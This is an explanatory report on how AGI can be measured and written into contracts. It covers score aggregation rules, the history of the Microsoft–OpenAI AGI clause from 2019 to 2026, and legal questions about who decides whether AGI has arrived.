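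Reynolds also proposed repeating the tests later. A system might score 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems in a new session a day later. A single test would record only the 70%, and no rule for combining scores could recover the missing result. The second score is probably more useful for a contract that depends on long projects.

The division into domains matters as much as the weights. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately. Merging them would give GPT-5 a combined memory score of 20 on the 100-point scale, the average of 0 and 40. Its mean over nine domains would be 61, and its lowest domain score would rise from 0 to 20, even though the model had not changed.

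Giving domains equal weight doesn't make their scores comparable either. As Reynolds notes, even if law and mathematics are both scored from zero to one, a gain of 0.05 isn't necessarily the same amount of progress in both. Domains where systems' scores differ widely will also affect rankings more than domains where the scores are about the same, whatever the official weights.

### Scores for newer models

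The AGI Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now dated, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still showed only those two models. A November 2026 paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, still relied on the original scores.

Models have since improved on other measures. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5. These figures can't be converted into an AGI Score, because the index combines different tests and doesn't run from 0 to 100. Finding out whether a 2026 model has overcome GPT-5's lack of memory would require running the memory tests again.

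A drafter might prefer a commercial index that its publisher keeps up to date, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, and GPT-5.2 led the new version with a score of 51. Replacing easy tests with hard ones can lower a model's average, so if a clause doesn't specify a version of the index, a model could stop meeting it without getting any worse.

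### A stricter average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepted the ten domain scores but rejected the arithmetic mean, because it lets a system seem general while it fails entirely at something essential. Fourati's alternative is a family of averages that runs from lenient to strict:

AGI_p = ( (1/n) × Σ max(sᵢ, ε)^p )^(1/p), when p is not 0

AGI_0 = ( Π max(sᵢ, ε) )^(1/n), when p is 0

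Here n is the number of domains and sᵢ is the score in domain i, from 0 to 100. Σ means adding over all the domains, and Π means multiplying over them. The exponent p controls how far strength can make up for weakness. The first formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p to return to the original scale. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The first formula doesn't work at p = 0, so the geometric mean replaces it there. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

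Epsilon (ε) is a tiny floor, which Fourati set at 0.000001. max(sᵢ, ε) is the larger of sᵢ and ε, so a score of zero becomes ε. Without the floor, a score of zero would make the calculation impossible when p is negative.

Fourati then averaged the results over a range of p, so that nobody has to choose a single value:

AGI_AUC = 1/(p_max − p_min) × ∫ AGI_p dp

The sign ∫ stands for the area under the curve (AUC) when AGI_p is plotted against p from p_min to p_max, and dp marks p as the quantity that varies. Fourati used −1 and 1 as the limits, so the area is divided by 2 to give the curve's average height.

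| Value of p | Worked profile | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 45 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| AGI_AUC | 45 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati used the earlier total of 58 for GPT-5, which falls to 24 on the combined measure. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7. The worked profile falls less, to 45, because its weakest scores are 20 rather than zero. That profile would pass a mark of 50 for any p above about 0.35, so the drafter's choice of p could determine whether it passes.

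GPT-5's zero for memory storage also makes its combined score depend heavily on ε, the small value that replaces a zero. The true geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati's 16 appears to come from replacing the zero with 0.0001%, whereas a floor of 1% would have produced about 39. A clause based on this formula would have to specify ε, and a negotiator who overlooked it as a technical detail could lose the argument because of its value.

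Small changes in scores near zero have large effects on AGI_AUC too. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 with a memory storage score of 30 and no other improvement. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, but by Fourati's formula its AGI_AUC would more than double, to about 54. Such a large increase may be right for a system that can remember things for the first time, but it also means that a few lucky answers on one test could change the AGI_AUC a lot.

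As outside evidence for the measure, Fourati cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance, and a different range for p would have produced a different total.

Strict averages also need tests of similar difficulty. Fourati applied the method to 17 published benchmarks, including MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems on which GPT-5.1 scored 1%. Leaving out that test raises the model's harmonic mean from about 11 to about 28, but its arithmetic mean only from 58 to 62. Most people would presumably do badly on the test too, so a low score is poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

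### How strict a test of generality should be

Under a lenient rule, a system can qualify as AGI despite a disabling weakness. If a contract had defined AGI as an AGI Score of at least 50, GPT-5 would have met the definition in 2025 with a score of 57. Yet it scored zero on tests such as recalling what a user had discussed with it the day before, an ability it would need to manage a three-month project for a client.

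Burnell and colleagues come close to an every-domain rule for this reason. They give no overall average for their ten abilities, and they argue that a system that lags behind people in even one of them clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. The top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale is equally demanding. According to *Defining AI Agents*, it requires a system to handle every human cognitive task across all domains.

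However, many people would fail a strict every-domain rule. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median adult in all ten abilities as matching at least half of the adults in their sample, which understates the achievement. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one adult in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them (0.5 to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still below half. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related objection, that people routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with very large numbers. A rule that requires success at everything would therefore exclude humans, the only existing example of general intelligence.

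An every-domain rule can also let one trivial gap block a trigger forever, as audio production could in the earlier freelance example. If the passing mark were 50, a system that scored 100 in nine domains and 49 in the tenth, because it cannot keep a beat, would not be AGI. Adding a domain to the list can lower the lowest score but never raise it, so a party that wants to delay the trigger has a reason to keep proposing more. Fourati also points out that the result changes only when the weakest ability improves, so it would not reflect years of progress elsewhere.

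Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose a system is good enough in all ten domains but has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each test. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Repeated tests would reduce the problem, as long as the contract said how many attempts to allow and how to combine the results.

A reasonable compromise is to require a high average and add a minimum only in the domains where failure would defeat the purpose of the document. A licence to use AI for office work might require an average of 80 and at least 50 in memory and reasoning, but set no minimum for rhythm. The parties would still have to argue about which domains need a minimum, but this is more useful than arguing about the value of p, because each side can say what would go wrong without a particular minimum.

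Reynolds illustrates the need for such minimums with a hypothetical law firm that tests an AI research assistant. The firm will accept defects in no more than 3% of memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. In the test, defects remain after review in 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses and 18 of 200 on reasonable notice. If nine in ten requests concern termination clauses, the average defect rate is about 1.4%, which is within the firm's limit. Reynolds would judge the two uses separately, because a rule based on the average would approve the assistant for both, even though 9% of its memos on reasonable notice are still defective after review.

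### Different rules for danger and generality

An AI system can be dangerous without being general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can run sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems.

Suppose a system scores 100 in cyberattacks and 20 in each of nine other domains. Its arithmetic mean is 28 and its geometric mean is about 23, so a rule that uses either mean with a threshold of 50 would class it as safe, as would a minimum rule. But the system's weakness in other domains doesn't reduce the harm from a cyberattack on a hospital. An any-domain rule would flag this system, and companies' safety frameworks generally follow that approach.

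An any-domain rule, which counts a system as AGI if it performs well enough in any one domain, would be useless because even AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, would qualify. Calling a system general implies that it can handle many different kinds of task, so the rule has to take account of the system's weaknesses.

Danger rules are more complicated when a single danger requires several abilities. "Pandemic AI", for example, must be able to both design a pathogen and produce it. If the system has to work alone, its weakest step limits the harm, so a minimum rule across the steps is sensible. If a trained biologist can do the laboratory work, the same rule would miss a real danger, because the person makes up for the model's weakness.

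The other problem is false alarms. If a framework tests for ten dangers, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, about 40% of harmless models will trigger at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Raising every threshold would reduce false alarms but would also let through more of the dangerous models. A second, more careful test after each alarm would usually be better, provided the safeguards apply until the result is in.

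A document can apply both kinds of rule to the same system. A partnership agreement, for example, could end a licence only when a system passes in nine of ten domains, but require safeguards as soon as it crosses the threshold for any one danger. A model with the profile in the worked example passes in only five domains, so the licence would stay in force. The model would still need safeguards if one of those five domains were cyberattacks.

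## Writing an AGI trigger into a contract: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The contract's definition of AGI started from one sentence in OpenAI's charter. The companies added a profit test in 2023 and an expert panel in 2025, then removed the trigger in April 2026. It was never activated. The contract had no list of domains in which to assess an AI's abilities and no rule for combining results across them.

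Only the 2019 agreement is public. Anyone studying the later versions has to rely on the companies' summaries and on press reports, which conflict on some important points.

| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence did not cover the AGI |
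| 2023 | Also "sufficient AGI": able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | Microsoft risked losing later technology |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Some rights and payments end, but Microsoft keeps the models until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Irrelevant to the published terms | Nobody | Payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 |

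### 2019: a licence for everything before AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In return, it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. But OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement of the deal that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", which left AGI itself with OpenAI.

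The public learned the contract's wording only in May 2026, during the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. The 36-page agreement was released about a week before closing arguments (Lopatto and Field, 2026). *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a report in The Verge, gives the definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

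The contract's definition uses the charter's wording but changes "systems" to "a system". This helps Microsoft a little, because OpenAI could not easily add up the work of several narrow products and call the total AGI. Otherwise the definition has the same gaps as the charter's.

OpenAI gave the decision to the board of its nonprofit parent. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's website: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." The website also said that any such system was excluded from Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and other commercial terms. This arrangement made sense for a charity whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, since it kept the most powerful technology out of an investor's hands. But it also let OpenAI alone decide when Microsoft's rights stopped.

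The 2019 announcement described AGI differently from the contract, and only the contract had legal force. The announcement described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master "more fields than any one human". A system with expert command of physics, chemistry and history would fit that description even if it failed at most paid work. But a system could meet the contract's definition by doing most office jobs slightly better than the people who hold them, without being a world expert in anything.

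Microsoft had reasons to accept such loose terms. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that Microsoft executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that month that if OpenAI succeeded, the real gain would come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

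A licence like this also needs to separate AGI from the technology that came before it, which a definition of AGI doesn't do. Suppose OpenAI uses a new training method in a model that Microsoft has licensed, then uses it again in a model that the board declares to be AGI. Microsoft would say that it had already licensed the method, and OpenAI would say that the licence didn't cover this use. A drafter can avoid this dispute by setting separate terms for finished models, their code and research methods, which is roughly what the two companies did six years later.

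### 2023: "sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT. AGI no longer seemed so remote, and the companies added a second test to their contract that year. WIRED reported in June 2025 that the test was called "sufficient AGI".

The Information had already reported the amount, about $100 billion, in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to the passage quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profit that its first backers, including Microsoft, could claim under their agreements.

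The figure came from OpenAI's finances. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making company beneath the nonprofit and limited how much investors could take out of it. Hood noted that Microsoft's limit was larger than 90% of public companies. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, which came up at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. The test therefore measures whether OpenAI's technology is valuable enough to pay its early backers in full, not what an AI can do.

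The threshold may have risen each year. A footnote in the memo provided for the investors' maximum entitlement to increase by 20% a year from 2025, which would take $92 billion to about $110 billion after one year and $191 billion after four. If the definition of AGI followed that entitlement, the same system could have met it one year and missed it the next. Whether the definition did follow it is unclear from the published reports.

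Because the test was "ability", OpenAI did not have to earn $100 billion first. It had to produce evidence that its technology could earn that much, and Microsoft had to agree, although it reportedly could not refuse unreasonably. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it would have been far from meeting a test based on profits already earned. Under the ability test, it could claim success in a year of heavy losses by presenting a forecast. The two companies would then have argued about market size, prices and costs, and a court might have had to decide whether Microsoft's doubts were reasonable.

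Reports differ on how the profit test related to the charter wording. The Decoder describes a single definition that required a system both to outperform humans at most valuable work and to be able to generate the profits. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) says Microsoft risked losing future versions if either the board declared AGI or the technology reached the profit threshold. The passage Willison quotes mentions only the profits. WIRED reported that the board could declare AGI by itself under the charter wording, but that a separate claim of "sufficient AGI" needed Microsoft's approval.

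The accounts that describe two routes to declaring AGI fit later events best. Microsoft was clearly worried about OpenAI's board in 2025, and it would have had little reason to be if every declaration had needed both the profits and Microsoft's agreement.

Sources also conflict on what would have happened after an AGI declaration. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The Information later reported that Microsoft had access through 2030 unless the board decided to cut it off, and GeekWire interpreted the court documents to mean that Microsoft would have lost access to future models after a declaration. The account in which Microsoft could lose access has more support, and it also explains the hard bargaining that followed.

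### Two systems that the profit test misjudges

Suppose OpenAI builds a system called Coder, which writes excellent software but is poor at everything else. Customers pay $60 billion a year for it and it costs $35 billion a year to run. Its profit is therefore $25 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion in four years. OpenAI could argue much sooner, from signed contracts and one year of accounts, that Coder has the *ability* to generate $100 billion. Coder would then count as "sufficient AGI" even though it can't plan a marketing campaign or edit a video.

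Coder's status also depends on competition and accounting, which are unrelated to its skill. If a rival's cheaper product forces OpenAI to halve its prices, revenue falls to $30 billion and Coder loses $5 billion a year. It then no longer meets the definition, even though it writes code as well as before. With prices unchanged, if accountants charge the original Coder $20 billion a year for training its successors, its annual profit is $5 billion and reaching $100 billion takes 20 years. The reported wording has no deadline, so OpenAI could say that Coder still meets the definition.

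Suppose OpenAI builds Generalist, which works without supervision and outperforms professionals in 90 of 100 kinds of paid work, and those 90 account for most wages. OpenAI gives it away, as a company with a charitable mission might, and spends $20 billion a year on running it. Generalist will never earn a profit while it is free, but OpenAI could argue that 500 million people would pay $10 a month for it. That would bring in $60 billion a year and leave $40 billion after costs, enough to reach the threshold in two and a half years. Microsoft could refuse to accept this because nobody has ever paid for Generalist and the number of subscribers is a guess, and it would be hard to call that refusal unreasonable.

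| Reading of the contract | Coder | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Charter wording alone | Not AGI | AGI |
| Profits already earned | AGI after four years | Not AGI |
| Ability to generate profits | AGI | Disputed |
| Both charter wording and ability to generate profits | Not AGI | Disputed |
| Either one is enough | AGI | AGI |

The profit test is an extreme compensatory rule, since one skill can make up for the lack of all others if customers will pay enough for it. The test, as The Information reported it, also refers to "systems" in the plural, so ten narrow products that could each generate $10 billion might qualify together. The singular wording of 2019 had made that harder.

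A profit figure has some advantages, since auditors can check past earnings and a developer can't reach $100 billion by training on the answers to a test. But the contract gave up much of this by counting the ability to earn the profit rather than actual earnings. If the parties mainly wanted the licence to end once the early investors had been paid, they could have written "when investors have received $100 billion", which would have needed no forecast and no definition of AGI.

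### 2025: pressure to remove the clause

OpenAI had begun to doubt the clause before its dispute with Microsoft became public. In December 2024 it discussed removing it to attract more investment, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Data Center Dynamics. OpenAI wanted data centres that might cost $100 billion each, and a company was unlikely to pay for one if OpenAI's board could then deny it access to the results. Altman told a conference that month that OpenAI would have chosen a different structure if it had known how much capital it would need, and spoke of treating AGI as a "mile marker".

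In 2025 Microsoft pushed to have the clause removed. By then it depended on OpenAI far more than it had in 2019. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, later testified that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it was outsourcing much of its core development. Ticong reports that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI with OpenAI's research, and elsewhere describes the ban more broadly, as one on pursuing AGI without OpenAI. Under either version, Microsoft had limited freedom to build a replacement for OpenAI's best technology, which it could lose at a time OpenAI chose.

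An unpublished paper by OpenAI researchers became part of the dispute. *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities* sorted AI systems into five stages and avoided a single definition of AGI, WIRED reported in June 2025. People familiar with the discussions told WIRED that the Microsoft contract had come up as an obstacle to publishing it. OpenAI described the work as an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific paper.

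Such a paper could have been awkward for OpenAI, whatever the company's reasons for holding it back. If OpenAI's own researchers had publicly placed its models on a low level, Microsoft could have used that to dispute a declaration of AGI soon afterwards. A scale also suits uneven systems better than a single threshold, but the contract needed a threshold, so someone would still have had to decide which level ended the licence.

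Each company had leverage over the other. OpenAI wanted to convert its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. Microsoft could block the conversion because the 2019 agreement gave it approval rights over major decisions. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. The threat was useful partly because the definition was so vague that Microsoft could not be sure a court would overturn the board's decision.

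The companies signed a memorandum of understanding on September 11, 2025, which gave them 45 days to settle the terms. They announced the final agreement on October 28.

### October 2025: a panel with less to decide

Under the new terms described in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The agreement also separated rights that a single declaration had previously put at risk all at once.

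| Right or duty | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products, including those built after AGI | After 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | When the panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever is earlier |
| Microsoft's exclusive IP rights | At AGI |
| Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, through which other software uses the models | At AGI |
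| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | When the panel verifies AGI |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft may use to develop AGI with OpenAI's IP | When OpenAI declares AGI |

Microsoft's largest risk was gone. Even if the panel verified AGI the following week, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models for seven years, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It held about 27% of the restructured company, worth roughly $135 billion, with no cap on its returns, so it would share in the gains if AGI made OpenAI much more valuable.

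A lot of money would still have depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, and its revenue in 2025 exceeded $20 billion. That share was worth at least $4 billion a year, or about $330 million for every month that verification came earlier or later. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to prefer a slow verification.

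The panel could not act until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI's text gives the panel only the power to verify a declaration, though GeekWire and Ticong both suggest that the power to make one moved to the panel. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, nothing in the published terms would have let Microsoft or the panel raise the question. OpenAI might have stayed silent if, for example, Azure's exclusivity did it little harm and a declaration would have brought unwelcome attention from regulators.

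The published terms also treat declaring AGI and verifying it as separate steps, but don't explain what applies between them. The compute limits applied "prior to AGI being declared", so they would apparently have ended as soon as OpenAI declared AGI, even if the panel later rejected the declaration. Exclusivity lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which could mean until the declaration, the panel's decision or the day AGI first existed. The confidential contract may well be clearer, but a drafter working from the summary should choose one event and use the same words for it throughout.

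The research rights had a possible loophole. OpenAI defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop its models, along with any models meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft would lose its rights to research IP once the panel verified AGI, but would keep its rights to the architecture, trained weights and code of other models. On a natural reading, OpenAI could then have kept its most capable model from Microsoft by using it only inside the company. Such a model could be extremely valuable, because OpenAI could use it to design later products.

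The compute limits are also hard to judge, because OpenAI said only that they were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. If the limit was ten times the largest training run of 2025, and the largest runs grew fourfold each year, the leading models would reach it in about 20 months, long before 2030.

The announcement does not define AGI or specify how many experts would sit on the panel, who would appoint them or what evidence they would need. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that Altman told a livestream audience the same day that AGI would be "this process over a number of years that we're in the middle of". He thought it more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 than to find a definition that satisfied everyone. That view is reasonable for directing research, but the panel would have had to choose a date because the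 revenue share would stop on a particular day.

The heads of the two companies still disagreed about what AGI was and what the panel would be looking for. Reuters notes that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Earlier that year, Nadella had dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred to wait for 10% growth in the world economy. Altman's remark did not trigger anything in the contract, because a comment on a podcast is not a formal declaration.

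### 2026: fixed dates replace the trigger

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new investment, including money from Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own terms had not changed, including the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it (OpenAI, 2026). Readers could not tell what that definition was, because the 2019 agreement was still confidential. The known candidates were the charter wording, the profit test or some combination of the two. The profit test had a further problem, because its $100 billion figure seems to have come from caps on Microsoft's returns, which the October agreement had removed.

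The assurance lasted two months, until Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement on April 27 in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

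The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and GeekWire reported in May that the companies had removed it. The inference is strong for the payments and the licence but weaker for research rights, because the April summary doesn't mention those rights or the panel. Research rights had been due to end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030.

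Microsoft did not publish the size of the cap, but The Information reported that it was $38 billion, according to GeekWire's trial coverage. If OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue and the cap covers only payments under the new deal, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. At a hypothetical $60 billion a year, that would take a little over three years. The cap gives OpenAI one of the benefits of a finding of AGI, an end to the payments, without anyone having to judge its technology.

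Microsoft and OpenAI most likely did not revise their partnership again in July 2026, though some later reports suggest they did. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on July 28, says that the companies had revised it "again", but the terms it lists are those of April, including the non-exclusive licence through 2032 and the capped payments through 2030. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), a review of the relationship published in August by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, dates the latest update to April and mentions no change in July.

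### What the dates solved and what they gave up

The fixed dates removed the need to define AGI, because the end of 2030 doesn't depend on any forecast, benchmark or expert opinion. That certainty matters more as the sums grow. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, as 陆 reports from the company's regulatory filing, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that period. A disputed declaration of AGI could have suddenly put a good part of that income in doubt. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have found it hard to value the company without knowing whether it would owe Microsoft a fifth of its revenue.

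The dates also removed a reason for OpenAI to exaggerate a model's abilities and for Microsoft to play them down. Under the October terms, OpenAI could save billions by persuading a panel that a model was AGI, and Microsoft could gain by disputing it. Microsoft has meanwhile started to use its freedom to compete. In June 2026 it released seven models of its own for tasks such as coding, image editing and speech. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) links these models to the looser partnership.

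But with a fixed deadline, OpenAI could gain by holding back an important release, because Microsoft's licence covers a model finished in late 2032 but may not cover one finished a few months later. The contract can reduce this problem by covering any model whose training began before the deadline, although the parties would then need to define when training begins.

The more serious loss is that the contract no longer reserves AGI for an organisation controlled by a nonprofit. The 2019 clause did so to keep the most powerful technology from automatically going to the largest investor. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will now have a licence to it for about four years. The October agreement at least required safety guardrails for models built after AGI, but it is unclear from the April summary whether that requirement survives.

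In practice, the old clause was probably more useful as a bargaining tool than as a safeguard. OpenAI's board would have had to invoke it against Microsoft, the company's main source of money and computing power, using a definition that Microsoft could challenge in court. Still, it was the only term in the partnership that, unlike a fixed date, became stricter as the technology became more powerful.

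Reuters suggests a compromise borrowed from industries that have faced the same problem. Catastrophe bonds pay insurers after rare disasters, and vague wording in their terms led to lawsuits, including a five-year fight over a hurricane in 2008. Issuers have since moved towards tying payment to conditions anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Similarly, buyers of experimental drugs often promise a further payment if the US regulator approves the treatment by a certain date.

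The comparison with drugs is closer, because a regulator decides for its own reasons and neither party controls it, but AI has no equivalent approval that a contract could use. The comparison with hurricanes is limited because an insurer can't change the wind, while OpenAI can train a model for whichever test a contract names. A measurable trigger for AI would therefore need tasks that the developer hasn't seen, and a fixed fallback date in case nobody can agree on the result.

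Altman told CNBC in early 2026 that OpenAI was no longer making deals that end when AGI arrives, because AGI was a "near-term thing". But AGI could still trigger a payment to OpenAI, since part of Amazon's investment reportedly depends on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI.

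## Deciding who may declare AGI

If a payment from Amazon depends on OpenAI achieving AGI, somebody has to decide whether it has. Who decides can matter as much as the definition, because two honest people can apply the same wording to the same uneven test results and disagree. Agreements and lawsuits involving OpenAI have relied on five kinds of decider. In the table, "yes" means a finding that AGI has arrived.

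| Decider | Example | Who gains from a yes | Who gains from a no | How the loser can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Microsoft's licence, from 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft | Sue, alleging bad faith or a misreading of the definition |
| The other party's consent | "Sufficient AGI", from 2023 | OpenAI | Microsoft | Sue, alleging an unreasonable refusal |
| Expert panel | October 2025 terms | OpenAI | Microsoft | Challenge the verdict on narrow grounds |
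| Court | Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit | Musk and, by his account, the public | OpenAI and Microsoft | Appeal |
| Undisclosed milestone | Amazon's 2026 commitment | OpenAI | Amazon, if OpenAI's shares have lost value | The parties can sue, but outsiders can't check |

### The board and its business partner

A developer's board can see unreleased models and internal tests, so it is better informed than any outsider, but it also represents one of the parties. In the complaint that began his first lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk (2024) argued that the board would always find a reason to delay declaring AGI. The previous board had fired Altman in November 2023 and lost the struggle that followed. Musk alleged that Altman had picked the new members with Microsoft's blessing and that they knew too little about AI to judge independently.

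Evidence from the 2026 trial partly supports him. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had objected to two possible board members, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Even so, Microsoft had some influence over who would decide whether its licence still applied.

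But Musk's prediction was too simple, because by 2025 OpenAI could use the threat of declaring AGI to get better terms from Microsoft. A board's incentives depend on what the company needs at the time, so they can reverse even if the contract stays the same.

A board that fails to declare AGI is harder to challenge than one that declares it too early. Under the 2019 terms, if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, Microsoft would have kept its licence and had no reason to complain. The public, whom OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit, would have lost out but had no rights under the contract.

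Requiring the other party's consent protects it from a surprise declaration but gives it a veto. The 2023 terms reportedly limited that veto by barring Microsoft from refusing unreasonably, which would have let OpenAI ask a court to review any refusal.

### When a definition is too vague to enforce

Delaware law governs Amazon's agreement with OpenAI, and Musk sued in California, so the law in those two states is a good guide to how a dispute might go. Courts in both states draw on the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. It requires terms to be certain enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken the contract and to choose a remedy.

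The promise in *Ladas v. California State Automobile Association* (1993) failed that test. Insurance salespeople argued that their employer had promised to keep their pay in line with the rest of the industry, but the court found that a promise to "consider" what other companies paid was too vague to create a duty.

A court would probably treat "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" differently. The phrase is unclear, but a judge can hear evidence about what work people do and how well a system does it. Courts are also reluctant to declare a term meaningless after the parties have relied on the contract for years, as Microsoft did in investing $13 billion. A court would more likely use the parties' emails, earlier drafts and public statements to choose between the competing meanings.

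When a definition is ambiguous, the result of a dispute can depend on who has the burden of proof. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S. International* (1960), a Swiss buyer ordered chicken from a New York company and received old birds fit only for stewing. The buyer said that "chicken" meant a young bird for frying or roasting. The judge found support for both meanings, and the buyer lost because it had the burden of proving the narrower one and failed to do so.

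Both sides of an AGI dispute could find support in the same uneven profile. The invented system described earlier beats professionals at 60 of 100 types of work, and those 60 account for 35% of wages. OpenAI could say that 60 out of 100 is "most" in ordinary English. Microsoft could reply that the parties wrote "economically valuable" because they meant to measure work by its value. The question would be close, though Microsoft's reading gives "economically valuable" more meaning.

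Courts sometimes interpret an unclear term against whoever wrote it. That would hurt OpenAI, since the 2019 definition came from its charter, but judges seldom rely on the rule when lawyers for two large companies negotiated the contract. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter that sets out its later payments to OpenAI, excludes the rule.

If a court found the definition too vague, the party relying on the trigger would usually lose. If a judge had removed the AGI exclusion from Microsoft's 2019 licence and left the rest in force, Microsoft would have had a licence with no AGI limit. In a contract where AGI triggers a payment, the investor could end up owing nothing. OpenAI would lose in both cases, so it had the stronger reason to ask for a precise definition.

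### Good faith and the power to decide

American contracts carry an implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which applies in particular when one party has discretion over something that affects the other, as OpenAI's board did. The board couldn't have called a spelling checker AGI to escape Microsoft's licence. Bad faith would be much harder to prove with an uneven but powerful system, because an honest board could defend either answer on whether it was AGI.

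Acting out of self-interest is not necessarily bad faith. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), the California Supreme Court let a landlord end a lease when the tenant asked to sublet, even though the landlord wanted the profit from higher rents for itself. The lease expressly gave it that right.

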